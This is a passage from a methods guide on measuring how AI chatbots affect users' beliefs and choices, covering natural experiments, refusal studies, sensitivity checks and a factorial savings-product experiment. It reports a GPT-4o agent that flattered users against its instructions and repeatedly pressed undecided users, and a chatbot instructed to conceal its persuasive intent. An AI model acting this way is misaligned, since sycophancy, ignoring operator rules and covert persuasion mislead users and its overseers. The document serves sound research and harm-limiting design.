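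Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on Friday, March 31, 2023, is the best-known case. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that programmers in Italy were less likely to release software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the first two business days of the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the four business days before the ban with the four after the weekend, leaving out Good Friday. Such short windows leave little time for other events to affect the results, but they can't show lasting effects.

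*Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban reduced Italian users' productivity by 8.7% in the short run. Searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose during the ban, so some people probably kept their access. If a quarter of the programmers kept their access and their productivity didn't change, the average drop among the rest would be 11.6% (8.7 ÷ 0.75).

Access can also expand, as it did when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to everyone. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studied this change by comparing 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, and the study detected no fall in ordinary web searches. Tests found no divergence between the groups before the feature opened to everyone, but a change to Gemini in the same weeks could still have distorted the comparison.

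Outages are usually too brief to show much about opinions or attachment. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) had knowledge workers go without language models for four days, longer than most outages, and then interviewed them. Interviews can show how people depend on a tool, but they don't measure the effect of losing it.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o looks like a good natural experiment on users' attachment to a model. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and announced the end of access for outside developers in February 2026 (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 public posts from the first 48 hours after the replacement and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. *Please, don't kill the only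 model that still feels human* (2026) found such expressions in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%.

These posts show that some users felt a loss. They can't show how common the feeling was, because people who didn't mind had little reason to post, and neither study compares affected users with unaffected ones. Evidence about behavior would require OpenAI's logs. If use by people who mostly used GPT-4o and people who mostly used another model had followed similar trends before the switch, an evaluator could compare how each group's behavior changed afterward.

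Even then, the result would be the total effect of replacing one model with another. Users called the new model cold, less creative and less reliable for complex work. If they then followed its advice less often, the cause could be lost rapport, worse information or weaker arguments. Attributing the change to rapport would again require the exclusion restriction. A ban is even less informative about pathways, because it removes the model's rapport, information and arguments at once.

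### Using the model's own randomness

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to estimate how refusals affect users. Kireyev took conversations with 15 models from two public collections and compared how often users sent another message after the model refused a request and after it answered a nearly identical one.

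Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the request reduced this to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the raw difference arose because people who make risky requests tend to leave early however the model replies. But for the original GPT-4, a 17-point drop remained after adjustment. Of the 13 comparisons with enough data, 7 showed a significant drop.

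Kireyev's results also show why continued use is a poor measure of satisfaction. With GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, though the effect was not statistically significant. Users repeated or escalated the request in 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. The method also requires the model's replies to vary, and Llama-2-13b refused 68% of risky requests, often so predictably that there were too few comparable answers.

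In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose that companies record the randomness in a model's replies. For each reply, the company would log an alternative the model could have sent and how likely that alternative was relative to the reply the user saw.

Suppose a model gives warm replies to 80% of users who are worried about money and 20% of the others, and the two groups are equally large. Worried users buy a savings product 5% of the time and the others 15%, whatever the tone. The log will show a purchase rate of 7% after warm replies and 13% after plain ones, as if warmth discouraged buying. Now suppose the model drafts two replies for each user and the company shows one at random. Among users who had one warm draft and one plain draft, chance alone decided which they saw, so the evaluator can compare the two tones without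 knowing who was worried. The purchase rate is 10% for both.

This solves the problem of who receives warm replies, but the warm drafts may still differ from the plain ones in other ways, such as having fewer facts. Athey and colleagues count those differences as part of the effect, because a company that made its model warmer would get them too. An evaluator who wants to measure only the emotional effect would need pairs of drafts that differ in warmth but match in facts and argument. The effect of one warm reply may also be a poor guide to the effect of months of warm conversation.

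### Negative controls and E-values

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect must be zero, so any apparent effect reveals bias. If customers who ask the chatbot about savings were more likely to have opened an account in the month before they asked, the chatbot can't have caused that difference. Athey and colleagues suggest a similar test using a reply that the model generated but the user never saw. If the warmth of that reply predicts purchases after accounting for the reply the user saw, the model is probably adapting its tone to the customer.

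*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) applies the idea to researchers who write with AI. A detector can flag an author only when they produce a paper, so the month of apparent adoption always looks productive. To avoid this bias, the study compares the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022 for authors flagged in 2023. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT existed should show no effect, and it gave about −0.9% and 0.0%. A similar bias can arise in companion logs if an evaluator dates the start of emotional use from the first emotional conversation. That date will often fall in a bad week, so users will seem to improve afterwards.

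Passing such a test doesn't rule out a confounder that affects only the real outcome. An E-value shows how strong that confounder would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the savings log, 12% of those who asked and 8% of those who didn't bought the product, so RR is 1.5 and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.4. A hidden trait could explain the whole association if it were 2.4 times as common among people who asked and made people 2.4 times as likely to buy. One of these ratios can be lower if the other is higher. In the example, intention to save accounted for the entire difference even though it was only twice as common among those who asked, because it made a purchase six times as likely.

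Whether an E-value of 2.4 is reassuring depends on the likely confounder. Traits such as age or region would rarely affect both asking and buying that strongly, but an existing plan to buy easily could. With 1,000 people in each group, the lower end of the 95% interval for RR is about 1.15, which has an E-value of only 1.6. The E-value also covers only confounding, not bias from misclassifying conversations or selecting long ones.

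### Who has the data, and what they could record

Privacy limits what even companies can study. Phang and colleagues kept the classifiers' labels and discarded the text, so nobody could later read a conversation to see why a label had changed. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user came back and described what had happened.

Outsiders have much less data. The public collections that Kireyev used come from research platforms popular with enthusiasts, and one has no user identifiers or timestamps. Donated chats come with consent and can be linked to surveys, but few people donate them. Of the 303 AI companion users in the survey behind Nguyen and colleagues' data, 167 agreed to share their chats and 130 supplied usable transcripts. Only 63 of those had usable timestamps, which an evaluator needs to establish the order of events. Naito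 points out that outsiders often can't tell which version of a model a user was talking to, because companies change models without announcing it.

Evaluators could ask companies to record:

- the exact model version, system prompt and sampling settings behind each reply
- for a random sample of replies, an alternative that the model could have sent and its relative probability
- short surveys of opinion, mood and trust, before and after use, from a random sample of users who agree to take part
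- purchases or other actions outside the app, for users who consent to the link
- each classifier's error rates, measured against human labels for every model version

A company retiring a model could withdraw it from randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart. Everyone would eventually lose the model, but in a random order, so evaluators would no longer have to assume parallel trends. Withdrawing a companion from people who depend on it can hurt them, so the company would need to warn users in every group and offer them support.

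## How would an evaluator design a study that separates all three pathways?

An evaluator who can recruit participants and write the model's instructions doesn't have to depend on a company's logs. For the savings product, the best design switches features of the assistant on and off independently. The alternatives either leave the pathways mixed together or need assumptions that are harder to check:

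| Method | What it estimates | Key assumption | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation regression | The part of an effect that runs through a measured mediator | Sequential ignorability | Crediting trust with the effect of a trait or of another mediator |
| Manipulated features | The effect of switching a model feature on | Each switch changes only its own feature | One switch changes several features |
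| Field experiment | The total effect of a model version in ordinary use | One user's version doesn't affect other users | Mistaking rare exposure for weak persuasion |
| Archive of A/B tests | How effects on an outcome rise with effects on a mediator | An update's other effects are unrelated to its effect on the mediator | Crediting warmth with improvements that came with it |
| Usage logs | The association between use and later behavior | The log records everything that affects both | Mistaking who asks for what the chatbot does |

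With manipulated features, the evaluator can check much of the key assumption by reading the transcripts.

### Eight versions of one assistant

The evaluator builds an assistant in which information, persuasion and emotional engagement can each be turned on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, and randomly assigns one version to each participant.

- Facts: when this is on, the model volunteers ten facts about the account, including drawbacks such as the 4.5% rate ending after six months. When it is off, the model gives a fact only if the user asks.
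- Advocacy: when this is on, the model recommends the account and argues for it. When it is off, the model helps the user think without recommending anything.
- Warmth: when this is on, the model takes a personal interest in the user and validates their feelings. When it is off, the model is polite but impersonal.

A ninth group reads a page of product terms and doesn't talk to an assistant. Without this group, the experiment could show which features matter but not whether talking to any of these assistants raises sales.

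Advocacy without facts is the hardest combination to build. The conspiracy experiment *Just the facts* varied the two separately. Removing the aim to persuade but keeping the facts made no detectable difference (0.55 points, 95% interval −3.7 to 4.9), while the effect fell sharply when the model was told to persuade without facts. But that instruction ruled out reasoned counterarguments as well as evidence. In the savings study, a model advocating without facts should still reason from what the user has said, for example that they want to stop dipping into their holiday money.

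Warmth is easier to isolate if the model doesn't write the warm replies from scratch. *The Decision to Verify* avoided generating warm answers independently of the neutral ones, so that they would differ only in style. In a live chat, one model could draft each reply and a second could adjust only its tone.

The evaluator should also give every version the same target length. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-budget experiment, explanations tailored to the user's background ran about 21 words longer, and both tailoring and warmth made the answers easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. Because the manipulations changed length and readability, the adjustment couldn't show which of these differences mattered.

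A single warm conversation tests the effect of friendliness more than the effect of attachment. To test attachment, the evaluator could have the model talk warmly with participants about other subjects for several weeks before introducing the savings product.

### What each comparison estimates

Suppose the eight versions produce these purchase rates:

| Version | Facts off | Facts on | Effect of facts |
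|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no advocacy | 8% | 9% | 1 pp |
| Warm, no advocacy | 8% | 12% | 4 pp |
| Neutral, with advocacy | 10% | 11% | 1 pp |
| Warm, with advocacy | 10% | 14% | 4 pp |

Let Y(f, a, w) be a user's outcome with facts, advocacy and warmth each set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). The main effect of facts is the average of Y(1, a, w) − Y(0, a, w) over all users and all four settings of the other switches:

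(1 + 4 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 pp

The main effects of advocacy and warmth are 2 and 1.5 points. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines 2³ − 1 = 7 effects for three switches: three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three. In this example, facts and warmth interact, because facts add 4 points in a warm conversation and 1 point in a neutral one.

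All three features together raise purchases from 8% to 14%, or 6 points. As in the earlier example of facts and warmth, the share due to each depends on how the evaluator measures it:

| Measure | Facts | Advocacy | Warmth | Sum as a share of 6 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the feature to the plainest version | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Removing it from the fullest version | 4 | 2 | 3 | 150% |
| Averaging over all settings | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 100% |

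The averages add up to 100% only because this example has no three-way interaction. Even then, they don't describe any particular product. A company that already volunteers facts would lose 3 points of sales by making its assistant neutral, while a company that doesn't would lose nothing.

Yazan and colleagues found a strong interaction of this kind. Warmth and tailoring each reduced persuasion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when used alone, so if their effects simply added up, using both would reduce it by about 14. The assistant with both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the one with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

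Regression output is easy to misread here because the meaning of a "main effect" depends on how the analyst codes the switches, as the statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. If off is 0 and on is 1, and the model includes interactions, the coefficient for warmth is its effect with the other features off, which is zero in the example. If off is −½ and on is ½, the coefficient is the average effect, 1.5 points.

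Testing fewer versions is cheaper but can mix effects together. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) covers experiments that run only some of the combinations. If the evaluator tested only the three versions with one feature and the version with all three, the estimated effect of advocacy would be

(14 + 10) ÷ 2 − (9 + 8) ÷ 2 = 3.5 pp

although the true main effect is 2. The extra 1.5 points come from the interaction between facts and warmth.

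All of these are effects of model features, so they don't measure how much of a user's decision came from learning, argument or affection. If warmth raises sales only when the model gives facts, users may believe a friendly source more readily, or they may read its messages more carefully. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But a company or regulator can change how warm the model is, and the experiment shows what would happen to sales if the model stopped being warm.

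### Checking that users received the intended version

A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027, first posted in September 2026), Nepal, Soh and colleagues audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four days of career planning. They coded all 17,930 turns from two studies, using language models tested against human coders.

In the larger study, the prompt instructed the agent not to be overly agreeable, but the agent praised or reassured participants in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third when brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. The prompt also called for gently challenging questions, but the agent challenged participants in only 1.2% of turns, and 55% of participants were never challenged. It did better with a rule that is easy to check, keeping 72% of its replies within the two-sentence limit.

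The smaller study used a prompt that didn't ask for challenge, and the rate of challenge was 1.1%. If an evaluator had randomly assigned people to these two prompts to learn whether challenge helps them, both groups would have received almost no challenge. The experiment would probably have found no effect, and the evaluator might have concluded that challenge doesn't matter. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but the behavior was so rare that their disagreement hardly affects this conclusion about the experiment.

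The evaluator therefore needs to count claims, recommendations and warm phrases in a pilot, before the main study. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Switch turned on | Claims per chat | Recommendations per chat | Warmth rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| Advocacy | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| Warmth | −1 | 0 | +3 |

The advocacy switch also adds three claims, so part of its effect on purchases would come from information. The evaluator should rewrite the instructions and repeat the pilot until the off-diagonal numbers are close to zero. Subtracting the claims' effect afterwards would require knowing how much each claim affects purchases.

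Such spillovers are common. The prompt that led Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot to raise more supporting arguments also made its tone more flattering and agreeable in all 30 tasks.

Evaluators need to check separately whether participants perceive the chatbot as intended. Genç and colleagues gave a fundraising chatbot eight personalities and asked a separate group of 193 people to identify them. People recognized optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59%. When the chatbot was supposed to be both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognized it as submissive, possibly because optimism sounds confident.

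Averages can hide uneven treatment. In the career study, the share of replies within the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The share of turns with praise ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. Nepal and colleagues recommend rules that evaluators can check in a transcript, such as no more than one affirming clause per turn. For the savings assistant, the prompt might require all ten facts by the fourth reply and cap the number of recommendations.

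If the model still fails to follow its instructions in some conversations, the evaluator should keep them in the analysis under the version originally assigned. How a model behaves depends partly on the user. People who received more praise from the career agent ended with more doubts about their careers, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for initial doubts, since people who started with more doubts had drawn more praise. Comparing only the conversations that followed the instructions could reintroduce this kind of confounding.

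### Beliefs, the choice and a later choice

Before the chat, every participant rates their interest in the account and takes a short quiz on savings products. Afterwards, they repeat both and rate how strong the case for the account was and how much they trust the assistant. These answers show whether volunteering facts taught people anything and whether warmth raised trust.

All nine groups should answer the first questions. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who received advice stated a preference before chatting, while the control group, which received no advice, went straight to its final decision. The difference between them therefore combines the effect of the advice with any effect of having stated a preference.

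Asking about trust after the choice invites people to justify what they did, but asking just before the choice may influence it. The evaluator can randomly assign half of the participants to each order and compare the two groups.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to the savings example. In it, 400 employed South Koreans divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. They then saw a fixed AI recommendation, either aggressive or conservative, with or without a short rationale, and could revise their choice. A performance-based bonus gave them a reason to choose carefully.

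About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Adding the rationale made no detectable difference, so the recommendation itself seems to have mattered more than the explanation. However, a simple comparison of the 200 people who saw a rationale with the 200 who didn't could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for initial portfolios would make smaller differences detectable. The study also had no group without advice, and participants couldn't ask the AI questions.

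The savings study should use a real account. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants believed that a replay of past market data would decide the outcome of the bonus they staked, but no replay took place. An evaluator working with a bank could instead give each participant £20 to keep as cash or deposit. With participants' consent, the bank would report seven months later whether the account was still open and how much it held. The introductory rate would have ended by then, giving participants a reason to reconsider.

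### How many people?

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people. Kalla's open and covert political persuasion, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, show how wide the range can be:

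| Effect (standard deviations) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 |
| 0.017 | 54,300 |
| 0.034, adjusting for a baseline measure | 4,900 |

The third row shows that a weak manipulation requires a larger sample. If a switch changes its feature only half as much as intended and the effect shrinks in proportion, the study needs four times as many people.

The last row assumes that a measure taken before the chat has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Adjusting for it removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the outcome, so the required sample falls to 36% of 13,600, or about 4,900. A correlation that high is realistic when people rate the same opinion twice, but much less so for purchases, because interest beforehand predicts a yes-or-no decision poorly. At a correlation of 0.3, the required sample falls by only 9%.

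In the eight-version design, a "group" is everyone who has a given switch on, or everyone who has it off. A study with 4,900 people in each group needs 9,800 in total, or about 1,200 per version, and it can estimate all three main effects from those same people. The no-chat group is in addition to the 9,800.

The smallest main effect on purchase rates in the example is warmth's, at 1.5 points. With about 10% of people buying, the standard deviation is 30 points, so this effect is 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it reliably requires about 6,400 people on each side of the comparison, or 12,800 in total. Genç and colleagues had 360 people, about 45 per personality. Even when comparing one half with the other, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects on donations remain possible.

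An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect of the same size. With N people in total and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for a main effect and 4σ/√N for an interaction, which is the difference between two effects. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. In the example, warmth adds 3 points with facts and nothing without them, so the interaction is twice the main effect of 1.5 and needs no more people than the main effect does. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* makes the general point that the required sample depends on the interaction's shape.

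A study with too few people is likely to miss real interactions and exaggerate the ones it detects. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. According to the blog post, the interactions that do reach significance will appear, on average, more than three times their true size.

### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

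The evaluator can state in the consent form that versions of the assistant differ in the information they offer, in their tone and in whether they encourage people to choose the product. All participants should read the same wording, so that the wording alone can't create a difference between versions. This disclosure may still make the encouragement less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an intent to persuade reduced persuasion, but in *Just the facts* an explicit warning had no detectable effect.

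To measure the effect of the wording, the evaluator could randomly assign some participants to different wordings without giving the model the assignments. The disclosure study did this by not sending the assignments to the server that ran the chatbot, so the model could not adapt to them.

Hiding the advocacy might not make it more effective. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot had instructions to conceal its persuasive intent, compared with 61.2% without that instruction.

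Because real money is involved, every participant should see the full terms before opening an account and be able to close it later without penalty. This will probably reduce the measured effect of volunteering facts, since participants whose assistant volunteers none can still read the terms. The experiment therefore estimates what volunteering facts adds to a standard disclosure, which real bank customers also receive.

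Debriefing should correct false impressions as well as reveal the design. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a conversation that rebutted the false claims more than reversed their effect. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, written text and a compulsory comprehension quiz. As soon as participants in the savings study have made their choice, the evaluator should tell them what their assistant left out and how the account compares with others. The evaluator can use the consent form to ask permission to withhold the study's hypotheses until the seven-month follow-up. The later choice will reflect both the conversation and the correction, but every group will have received the same correction.

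The evaluator also has to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. Testing the results five times as data comes in, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. Under one common plan, the evaluator checks the results once halfway through, stops early only if the p-value is below about 0.005, and otherwise uses a threshold of about 0.048 at the end.

The study also needs separate rules to limit harm. A monitor outside the research team could suspend a version if it misstates the terms, or if unusually many of its users close their accounts after the debriefing. Within a conversation, the savings assistant should stop recommending the account as soon as a user declines. When the agent in the career study asked participants to decide and they replied without deciding, it almost always asked again, and the commitments it then obtained were the weakest in the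 study. Participants who received more of these requests also ended with more doubt, though indecisive people may have prompted more of them.
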